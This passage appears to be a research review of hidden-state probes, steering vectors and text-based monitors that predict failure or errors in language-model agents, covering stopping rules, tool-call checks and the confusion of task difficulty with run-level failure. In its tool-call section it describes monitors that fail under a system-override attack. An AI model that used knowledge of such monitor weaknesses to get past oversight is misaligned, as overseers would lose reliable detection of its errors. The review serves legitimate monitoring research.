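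The three vectors had cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19 at the layers where steering worked best. These are low but above chance, since random vectors with 2,560 numbers would usually be within 0.04 of zero. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger overlap, of 0.70 to 0.79, between refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Son, Kim and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models refused, so their vectors contrast refusing with answering. Itai and colleagues chose questions by their content, regardless of whether the model abstained, so their vectors may contain less of the general tendency to refuse. The studies also used different models and layers.

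Another way to separate doubt from refusal is to look at behavior that involves no refusal, such as hedging or a numerical confidence rating. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) identified 20 internal features that were active when a model expressed uncertainty. Boosting them made the model express doubt in up to 32 of 34 cases where it had wrongly sounded certain, and suppressing them removed correct expressions of doubt entirely. Adjusting the same features also changed 30 of 82 mistaken answers to "I don't know", so they influence both hedging and abstention. It did not change the model's numerical confidence, but this is weak evidence for separate mechanisms because the model already gave the highest rating a probability of 0.95.

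In the abstention test, the researchers boosted the features only on questions where they knew the model had made a mistake. This raised abstention accuracy from 72.7% to 82.7%, but an agent in use would not know which questions needed the boost. Applying it to every question might turn good answers into "I don't know". *Dr. No* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, reports a similar problem with prompts that ask a model to abstain when unsure. These prompts improved average scores mainly by making the model more cautious in general, rather than by helping it choose when to abstain.

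*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) built steering vectors for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty from the directions associated with words for doubt and certainty in three reasoning models. In published examples, adding these vectors made models hesitate even on simple questions, though this may only be because the vectors make words of doubt more likely. A score that combined token entropy with the hidden states' alignment with these directions predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.673 for entropy alone, so the directions seem to contain some information about errors as well as wording. The examples do not show that steering along them improves decisions.

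Confidence-related directions influence what models do, and some are specific to one kind of doubt. But much of their effect on abstention could come from a general tendency to answer or refuse. A more direct way to tell whether abstention depends on doubt or on this general tendency would be to erase a representation of doubt and test whether the model still abstains mainly on questions it would get wrong. The steering experiments on text models described here did not do this.

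### Alternative paths during reasoning

Confidence is a single number, but an agent choosing between two searches may also need to know what the other search was. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's hidden states contain information about the different answers its reasoning could still reach. They presented the study, *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML.

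*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single words that made GPT-3.5 switch from low to high confidence in a final answer. Researchers have since used its method, which substitutes other likely tokens at each position in a reasoning text, lets the model complete the text many times and records the final answers. Weighting these answers by the probabilities of the substituted tokens gives an outcome distribution, such as 60% for answer B and 40% for answer D. Analyzing one text this way can require generating millions of tokens.

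Zur and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.2 3B on four questions from sets of school mathematics, algebra and graduate-level science problems. They chose questions on which the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten samples. In one question, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. The model correctly calculated the cost as 25.00 but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss". At the word "loss", the distribution of final answers shifted from "3% profit" to "3% loss".

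To make a steering vector for the answer "3% profit", the researchers compared 500 generations that ended in this answer to 500 that ended in another. They added the vector from a chosen token onward and sampled ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that reached the target answer, minus the probability of that answer without steering. Steering worked fairly often before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across token positions in this example, steering success and the target answer's probability without steering had a correlation of 0.57 on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation for the four questions was 0.64.

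Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer when they are uncertain. But their correlation uses the probability of the target answer, not uncertainty over all the answers. It may also arise simply because a vector that favors "3% profit" is unlikely to work once the model has begun to calculate a loss. The vectors that best separated the answers came from late in the text, where the final answer had probably already appeared, so they may represent an answer the model has already written rather than one it could still reach.

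In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this distinction in four reasoning models. They sampled many continuations after each sentence of reasoning to estimate how likely the model was to show a behavior, such as complying with a harmful request. Probes trained on hidden states throughout the reasoning predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy on six sets of prompts. Probes trained only on the final answers did much worse. Steering vectors usually come from text that already shows the behavior, so they may miss the features that predict it. On two of the six sets, using the predictive probe to choose among candidate sentences steered gpt-oss-20b when ordinary activation steering did not.

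Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token, using ten algebra questions. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction:

| Source of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Hidden states of Gemma-2 2B reading the same text | 0.19 |
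| Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |

Llama's hidden states gave the best prediction, but another model that only read the text achieved about 89% of the improvement over always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore available in the visible reasoning. The remaining gap of 0.08 may reflect something specific to Llama's computation, or Llama may have represented the text in a form that was easier for a linear probe to use. The researchers also held out token positions rather than whole questions, so a test token could be right next to a training token.

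A probe might decode an outcome distribution from a hidden state even if the model doesn't represent each option separately. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a hidden state may reveal valid alternatives because it describes the situation, because the model has worked out the alternatives' consequences, or because the probe has learned to reconstruct them. In the Georgia example, a hidden state could encode that the question is ambiguous without encoding a separate candidate query for the US state. A probe trained on many ambiguous questions might still infer that query from the words in the prompt.

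To test for separate representations, a researcher would need to intervene on one option at a time. They would change the part of the hidden state that seemed to represent the US state, then check that the model became less likely to search for it while the relative probabilities of the other options stayed the same. Steering toward a whole answer or toward general doubt does not test this. The experiments so far show that confidence-related directions can influence behavior and that probes can partly predict which outcomes remain possible, but they do not show that an ordinary model separately represents each query it could have sent.

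## Predicting failure while an agent is running

An agent can make a fatal mistake in its first few steps and then spend dozens more on a task it can no longer complete. A developer who detected this early could stop the run and save the remaining computation. Predicting failure during a run is harder than judging a finished answer, because the agent may still recover, and because a monitor that checks every step has many chances to stop a run that would have succeeded.

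Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, built a stopping rule from hidden-state probes and measured how much computation it saved. They used three small open-weight models as agents: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In TextCraft, a text-based game, the agent works through recipes to craft an item. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop and buys the product a user has described. Each model did 800 runs in each environment, with eight runs on each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four on each of 200 WebShop tasks. A round is one action and the environment's response, and a run could last up to 20 rounds in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop.

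### Signals in the first rounds

Ruan and colleagues used linear probes to estimate, after each of the first six rounds, the probability that a run would eventually fail. The probes took as input the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. Each round had its own probe, trained only on runs that were still going at that point, and no run was scored with a probe trained on the same task.

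The probe could predict failure from the start in some settings but not in others. With Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, it had an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.59 after the first round, 0.90 after the third and above 0.92 later. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe became informative only after the second round.

These scores come from comparing runs of different tasks, so a probe could do well just by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines this possibility.

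### From a signal to a stopping rule

After each of the six rounds, the rule stops the run if the probe's estimate is above that round's threshold. The developer chooses a target for recall, which here means the share of would-be successful runs that the rule does not stop.

The recall of the whole run, meaning the share of would-be successful runs that no gate stops, depends on how much the gates' false alarms overlap as well as on each gate's false-alarm rate. Suppose that 100 runs would succeed and that each of two gates would stop two of them. If both gates would stop the same two runs, 98 survive. If they would stop different ones, 96 do. With six such gates, between 88 and 98 would survive. A developer could plan for the worst case, in which no false alarms overlap, but to keep 90% of successful runs, each of the six gates could then stop only about 1.7% of them, even if the gates mostly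 stopped the same ones.

Ruan and colleagues instead measured the combined effect of the gates:

1. They divided the tasks into a calibration set (20%), a validation set (20%) and a test set (60%).
2. They listed every way of giving each gate a minimum pass rate for successful runs. The options were 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, where 1 switches the gate off. Six options at six gates give 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations.
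3. For each combination, they used the calibration runs to set the thresholds. Each threshold was as low as possible while still giving 95% confidence that the gate met its minimum pass rate.
4. They simulated all six gates together on the validation runs, and recorded the recall and the tokens saved.
5. They kept the combinations whose recall was at least two percentage points above the target, and chose the one that saved the most. If none qualified, the rule never stopped a run.
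6. They tested the chosen rule on the remaining tasks.

The search can allocate the permitted false alarms to the points in a run where stopping saves the most computation. Stopping a failing run earlier saves more computation, but probes are often more accurate later in the run.

### How much computation the rule saved

The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random divisions of the tasks. The second column gives the result for the best rule with only one gate:

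| Environment and model | One gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall | Six gates, 97% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 | 31.6 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
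| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 26.4 |

Using several gates helped most in WebShop with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, where the signal appeared late. The savings also varied between splits of the same data, with a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop at 95% recall.

Average recall was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every setting, but individual divisions missed it more often. In a separate set of 20 divisions for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, recall fell below the 90% target four times. Without the two-point margin, it fell below the target eight times.

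With a 90% target, an agent that would have completed 50 of 100 tasks would complete about 45. Ruan and colleagues did not measure savings in time or money, or test whether using the saved tokens for new attempts would recover the five lost tasks. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) studies restarts of this kind in software engineering. Collecting the training data also takes computation. If it takes as much as 800 average runs, the rule needs about 1,330 further runs to save that amount when it cuts computation by 60.2%, and about 4,650 when it cuts it by 17.2%. These figures leave out the computation needed to extract the hidden states.

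To test whether the rule needed hidden states, the researchers replaced the probe with a classifier that used only the agent's behavior. Its inputs were the token probabilities of the agent's actions, the number of tokens generated, the length of the context and the number of earlier rounds with error messages. At the 95% target, savings fell from 41.6% to 9.9% for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, and from 42.2% to 24.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft. Adding the behavioral features to the probe did not improve it.

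The hidden states therefore contained useful information that these features did not. But the features are crude and don't capture what the agent wrote, such as whether it searched for the product the user wanted. A language model that read the same rounds would be a harder baseline to beat. Kirin found that a language-model reader matched a hidden-state probe on logic questions.

### How many successful runs a guarantee needs

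The two-point margin makes it more likely that the rule meets its target, but does not guarantee it. For a guarantee, the developer has to fix the rule and then test it once on new runs. Suppose that the rule lets a share p of successful runs finish. The chance that it lets all n successful runs in the test finish is pⁿ. A recall of p or lower can be ruled out with 95% confidence only if this chance is at most 5%, so the highest recall that n successful runs can certify is given by

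pⁿ = 0.05, or p = 0.05^(1/n)

The highest recall that can be certified is 0.05^(1/114) = 0.974 with n = 114 successful runs and 0.05^(1/299) = 0.990 with n = 299. These limits apply even to a rule that never stops a run, so no probe could be certified at 98% recall from 114 successes; that would take 149. If the rule stopped one of the 114, the certifiable recall would fall to about 0.959, and it could stop at most five and still be certified at 90%. An agent that succeeds on one task in five would need about 1,500 runs to produce 299 successes.

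The same arithmetic limits the individual gates. The calibration set in the main experiments had only 160 runs, including failures. A gate with a minimum pass rate of 0.99 needs 299 successful calibration runs before it can stop anything, so a gate with that setting was always off. A gate with a minimum of 0.98 needed at least 149 successes among the 160 runs. This probably explains why a simpler rule that used the same minimum pass rate at every gate saved nothing in any setting at the 95% target.

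Another way to control false alarms over a whole run comes from robotics. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a failure detector on the internal action representations of robot-control models. They used successful runs to calculate a time-varying threshold that a new successful run has at most a set probability, such as 5%, of ever crossing. This method doesn't require a search over gates, but like the certificate for the stopping rule, it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

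### When successful runs are rare

Ruan and colleagues also stress-tested their rule on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 of 477 runs. The early probe had an AUROC of 0.815, and at the 95% target the rule saved 10.7% of tokens with an average recall of 94.3%. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 runs. Its probe still had an AUROC of 0.764, but the rule saved only 2.4% of tokens at the 95% target and 4.3% at the 90% target.

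The shortage of successful runs seems to have mattered more here than the quality of the signal. If a fifth of the tasks were used for calibration, as in the main experiments, the calibration set would contain about 21 successful runs. That is enough for a gate with a minimum pass rate of 0.85, which needs 19, but not for one with a minimum of 0.90, which needs 29.

Ruan and colleagues present this as the right way to fail, because a rule without enough data does not interrupt the agent. This also means the method helps least with an agent that usually fails, where stopping early could save the most.

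### Monitors that read only the text

Developers without access to a model's hidden states may still be able to read what the agent writes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin predict failure from how an agent's reasoning moves between broad plans and small details.

Their method divides the reasoning into chunks and has a language model judge which of two chunks is more abstract. "Find out why the parser fails" is more abstract than "change the index on line 40", for example. A standard ranking model then gives each chunk a score s that fits these judgments:

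P(chunk i is more abstract than chunk j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

A difference of 1 between two scores means a 73% chance that the language-model judge picks the higher one. The scores form a curve over the reasoning, and a classifier predicts failure from the curve's shape. In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin also recover the scores without the judge, using a smaller text model or text embeddings.

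The classifier predicted failures of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs, with an AUROC of 0.89. In another test, DeepSeek-V3.2 made five attempts at each olympiad-level science problem. Discarding attempts with poor scores raised the success rate from 58.2% to 68.0%, which is 39.5% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved. The method did not work on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on reasoning by Qwen3-30B.

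The text classifier's AUROC of 0.89 and the probe's best first-round score of 0.86 do not show that text is the better source, because they come from different agents and tasks. The classifier also used the shape of a reasoning trace, while the probe used only one round. A fair comparison would test both monitors on the same part of the same runs.

A text monitor may detect a failure too late to save much computation. The monitor in *Strained Coherence* (2026) flagged 16 of 44 coding runs by a Qwen model, and 15 of those failed, compared with 13 of the 28 runs it did not flag. But in the 15 flagged runs that failed, the median first warning came 84% of the way through the run.

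The mistakes often come much earlier. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven frontier models, and found that the decisive error occurred at a median of seven steps. A monitor caught only 18.2% of the failures. When it also received the task's requirements, it caught 28.8%, with false alarms on 2% to 3% of the early portions of successful runs. Hidden states might help detect an error before its consequences are visible, but neither of these coding studies tested hidden states.

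### Why early prediction may fail in longer runs

TextCraft and WebShop runs are short. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied longer runs, in which agents could make up to 80 tool calls while searching the web for answers to difficult questions. They tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured stated confidence and token probabilities at every step. Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85.

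Li and colleagues attribute the difference to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 86.8% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before an agent's last switch, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Low confidence early in a run may therefore be accurate about the current search but a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be correct.

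The pattern was weaker on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks on a command line. Stated confidence halfway through a task had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the model. Agents also switched approach less often, perhaps because their commands change files, which makes it hard to start again.

The study did not test hidden states. A probe that detects doubt about the current step would have the same problem as stated confidence, because the agent may soon abandon that step's approach. A probe trained on final outcomes might do better, for example by detecting whether the agent can generally answer this kind of question.

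Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, report that hidden states can predict results many steps ahead. They collected 22,714 runs in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B or Laguna-XS.2 tried to fix real software, with a median of 52 steps per run. Linear probes predicted whether the current version of the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83 on tasks they had not trained on. For Laguna, they also tried to predict whether the code would pass later in the run:

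| Steps ahead | AUROC, SWE-Bench-Verified | AUROC, SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model represents code it has not yet written. However, the median run contained only two edits, and the code keeps its label until the next edit. The code is often unchanged 25 steps later, so a probe could beat chance by recognizing its current state. A stricter test would include only cases in which an edit changed the label during those steps. The researchers compared the probes with others trained on shuffled labels, but not with a classifier that read the visible text, which often includes test results.

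### Checking individual tool calls

A monitor can also check each tool call before the software executes it, so it doesn't have to predict whether the agent will recover later. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested this on 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 750 requests, and a linear probe read the hidden state at the last token of the resulting call. The errors included missing arguments, invented tool names, and plausible but wrong argument values. A format check can catch many of these errors, but not a wrong value of the right type.

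The main analysis left out models that made too many errors. For most of the remaining models, the probes had AUROCs above 0.80 across most layers. A baseline computed from the call's token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. The probes also worked on kinds of error missing from their training data, with AUROCs above 0.75 for many models. But every request was a single exchange, with no earlier tool results or changes of plan.

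Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, found much weaker results in multi-step tasks. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages, and trained their probes only on runs without attacks. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong tool calls:

| Model | Condition | Hidden-state probe | Token entropy |
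|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No attack | 0.621 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No attack | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | No attack | 0.699 | 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | System-override attack | 0.431 | 0.758 |

Token entropy scored higher than the probe in every row, but only the difference in the last row remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In that condition, the probe ranked wrong calls as safer than right ones more often than not.

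Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Yeats and colleagues read the hidden state after the model had written the call, and found that middle to late layers worked best. Bhandari and Lingthep read it just before the call began, and only at the last layer. They also split only about 340 training examples per model among separate probes for different steps. Hidden states may still contain the relevant information, but a developer should not assume that a probe trained on ordinary runs will beat token entropy or work during an attack.

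The monitor in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) acts before the agent calls a tool. A linear probe predicts whether the agent needs one, and the software then writes the start of the model's response to match the prediction. This balanced accuracy and efficiency better than two prompt-based methods.

### Whether repeated runs have settled

Hidden states might also show that an agent has stopped considering alternatives. This is harmful when the agent settles on an interpretation before gathering evidence that would change its course, which Mehta and Datta (2026) call "premature commitment" in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions, with tools for searching and retrieving documents. For each question, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of runs at the agent's fourth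 step. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

When a question's runs had more similar hidden states, they also varied less in their number of steps (r = −0.35) and in the actions the agent took. Similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences between questions in how much the number of steps varied. But it did not predict whether the runs gave the same answer (r = −0.13, which could easily be due to chance).

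Average similarity also did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It was 0.903 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for those it usually answered with the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Repeating the same wrong answer is the multi-step counterpart of a committed error.

Much of the hidden-state similarity came from the documents the agent had read. Overlap in wording between the search results of different runs predicted variation in run length (r = −0.63) much better than hidden states did. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, hidden-state similarity added nothing measurable to the prediction. The experiment therefore found no latent uncertainty under the stricter test, which counts only what hidden states add to the visible text.

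The basic association also appeared in two other models, and in Llama on a second set of questions. In the original set, it appeared only on the easy questions (r = −0.57) and not on the hard ones (r = −0.02), where a warning would be more useful.

Mehta and Datta also built a monitor that needs only three partial runs. It distinguished stable from variable questions with an AUROC of 0.81, but this test seems to have used only the most and least variable fifths of the questions. With all ten runs, the same measure scored 0.97 on those two fifths and 0.73 on all questions.

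In a separate experiment, the agent received an instruction at step 3 to commit to a strategy. This reduced variation in run length by 28% compared with an equally long neutral instruction but did not improve accuracy, so making an agent more consistent does not necessarily make it more reliable.

The signal can help a developer decide whether to sample more runs. If the partial runs have diverged, further runs or more evidence may reveal something new. If they have converged, another run will probably follow a similar path, so the developer can skip it. Convergence is not a reason to trust the answer, which still needs to be checked against an outside source. A developer who already has several partial runs can also compare their search results, which predicts stability better than the signal does and requires no access to the model's internals.

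Variation in an agent's behavior gives some indication of whether its answer is correct. Mehta, in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, analyzed 8,000 runs of four models on 200 HotpotQA questions. When a model's ten runs on a question produced at most two distinct action sequences, accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model. When they produced four or more, it was 41% to 65%. Measures of this consistency detected failures with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.78.

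## Does the signal concern this run or only the difficulty of the task?

The probes that Ruan and colleagues tested could have scored well by detecting only how hard a task was, rather than whether a particular run had gone wrong. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to retry, because a new attempt may succeed if the first run went wrong but will probably fail if the task is too hard. Researchers have compared successful and failed runs of the same task to separate these explanations.

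### How a predictor can score well while ignoring the run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, by Mohsen EsfandyariDoulabi and six colleagues at North Carolina State University, starts with two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose that a predictor ignores the runs and gives each one the failure rate of its task, 0.1 or 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

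| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 81 | 81 |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 | 0 |
| Same task as the success | Same task as the failure | 18 | 9 (ties count half) |

The pooled AUROC, over all 100 pairs, is 0.90. The within-task AUROC, over the 18 pairs whose runs share a task, is 0.50 because both runs in each pair have the same score. The predictor identifies the harder task perfectly but gives no indication of which runs of a given task will fail.

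If w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

AUROC_pooled = w × AUROC_within + (1 − w) × AUROC_cross

w = Σ_u F_u S_u / (Σ_u F_u × Σ_u S_u)

Here F_u and S_u are the numbers of failed and successful runs of task u, and AUROC_cross is the AUROC computed only on pairs of runs from different tasks. In the Django example, w is 0.18 and AUROC_cross is 81/82, or 0.988. If the data include several models, u stands for one model's runs of one task.

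The share w shrinks as a benchmark grows. If every task has the same number of runs, w is at most 1 divided by the number of tasks, and it is smaller if tasks differ in difficulty. In 5,000 runs by the open-weight model Laguna-XS.2 on 500 coding tasks, w was 0.00068. Improving a monitor from random guessing to perfect discrimination within tasks would raise its pooled AUROC on those runs by only 0.0003. In all the main collections of runs that EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues analyzed, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or different models.

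### How the signal grows during a run

Their largest collection contains 80,036 attempts at coding tasks by SWE-agent, using three Llama-3 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on the text and behavior in the first few turns and tested them on new tasks. For comparison, they built a "difficulty oracle" that scores each run by how often the same model failed at the same task:

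| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The within-task signal is weak at first but grows as a run continues. More than half of the runs had ended by turn 20, so the later figures describe longer runs. To check whether this shift toward longer runs explained the growth, the researchers followed a fixed group of 63,657 runs that reached turn 10. The within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

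A second collection contains 67,074 runs by the much newer Qwen3-Coder-480B. In these runs, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, although the pooled AUROC was about 0.67.

Model strength may explain part of the difference. After ten turns of SWE-agent, the within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. In LiveClawBench, a collection of runs by 17 models, stronger models' failures also tended to be less predictable (a correlation of −0.66). The weakest model had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. But the collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, roughly 59 per model, so the figures for individual models are imprecise.

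LiveClawBench also shows that choosing a monitor by pooled AUROC can favor one that uses no information from the run. The benchmark's own difficulty ratings and subject labels predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for classifiers that read the run. Within tasks, those classifiers had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54.

Monitors from other research groups had the same weakness. EarlyEval, a released program for stopping agents early, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the Qwen3-Coder runs before the agent had done anything. After one step, its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues also rebuilt Automata, which summarizes an agent's actions as moves between a few states. Their version matched the published pooled result of about 0.80 on complete SWE-agent runs, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507.

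Tests of early prediction can also leak information about the future. Some studies evaluate a monitor 25% of the way through each run, but a developer can't locate that point until the run has ended. Automata had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run. The final length of the run, which a monitor can't know during the run, had an AUROC of 0.614 alone.

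Successful and failed runs of the same task can look very different once they are complete. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 runs per task from three models on customer service, function calling and simulated medical diagnosis, keeping only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They converted each action and each response from the environment into a text embedding, then trained a separate classifier for every task on about 33 of its runs. On each task's remaining runs, the best of these classifiers had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. The strongest of the three models had the most predictable runs in customer service, so stronger models are not always less predictable.

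A complete run can contain direct evidence of its outcome, such as a change to the wrong order, so these scores measure something closer to checking finished work than to forecasting. Gill and colleagues also trained a version that predicts the outcome partway through, using a few completed runs of the same task as examples. In customer service, it stopped 45% of runs early, predicted their outcomes with 84% accuracy and saved 20% of the steps. On the medical tasks, its accuracy was close to chance.

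### Hidden states when the task stays fixed

Hidden states could contain early signs of failure that do not appear in the text. To test this, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues reused runs that Silva and colleagues had collected from Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks. They fed the recorded tokens through each model again and saved the hidden states from layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 at the last token the agent had written by turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. They then used linear probes trained on other tasks to predict whether each run would fail.

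The mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only one combination of layer and turn was significantly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen. The probes worked as expected in control tests, scoring 1.000 on an artificial feature that contained the outcome and close to 0.5 on random noise.

Probes could also use the hidden states to identify the software repository, with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and to explain up to 98% of the variance in length. But length can be measured without access to the hidden states. For Laguna, a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every turn, by 0.029 to 0.093. The baseline's within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, which is close to chance.

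A result close to 0.5 does not prove that there is no signal. For Laguna, the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true value must be about 2.8 standard errors from chance:

0.5 + 2.8 × 0.0193 = 0.554

The test can therefore rule out a strong early signal in these runs, but it could easily miss a true AUROC of 0.53. The researchers also excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, which left 142 of the 203 Laguna tasks with both successes and failures.

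The probes could also have missed a signal about the individual run because of how they were trained. Their training data mixed runs of many tasks, so training could reduce the error just by finding directions that separate hard tasks from easy ones. A study of mathematical reasoning tested a probe that could not reduce its error this way.

### The same test on mathematical reasoning

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, used public data in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, attempted each of 128 math problems 256 times. An earlier study by Joey David had reported that hidden states could predict whether an answer would be correct after only four tokens of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut reproduced this result closely and then scored the same probe within problems, using the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures:

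| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested. The pooled AUROC fell sharply after the first few tokens, whereas we would expect it to rise if the probe detected how the attempt was going. Bulut suggests that the hidden state still reflects the question after four tokens, and that this information fades as the model writes more.

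Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the hidden states of all its attempts, to look for a signal the original probe might have missed. This removes anything that stays constant within a problem, including its difficulty. A probe trained on the remainder scored 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. So hidden states contain some information about the particular attempt, but not much on average.

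Most of the early signal came from a few problems. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three probes had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. On two of these three problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On problems the model usually got wrong, the probes detected no early difference between successes and failures.

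Difficulty alone can predict correctness as well as many published probes do. Bulut used the success rate of DeepSeek-R1's other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each of 192,315 answers was correct. The AUROC was 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

Bulut also ran a smaller test, with an analysis plan fixed in advance, on two models that had attempted each problem once. A baseline that used only the question and the identity of the model had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measures of token probabilities and hidden states from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. With only 33 runs in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for the gain was −0.054 to 0.167, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

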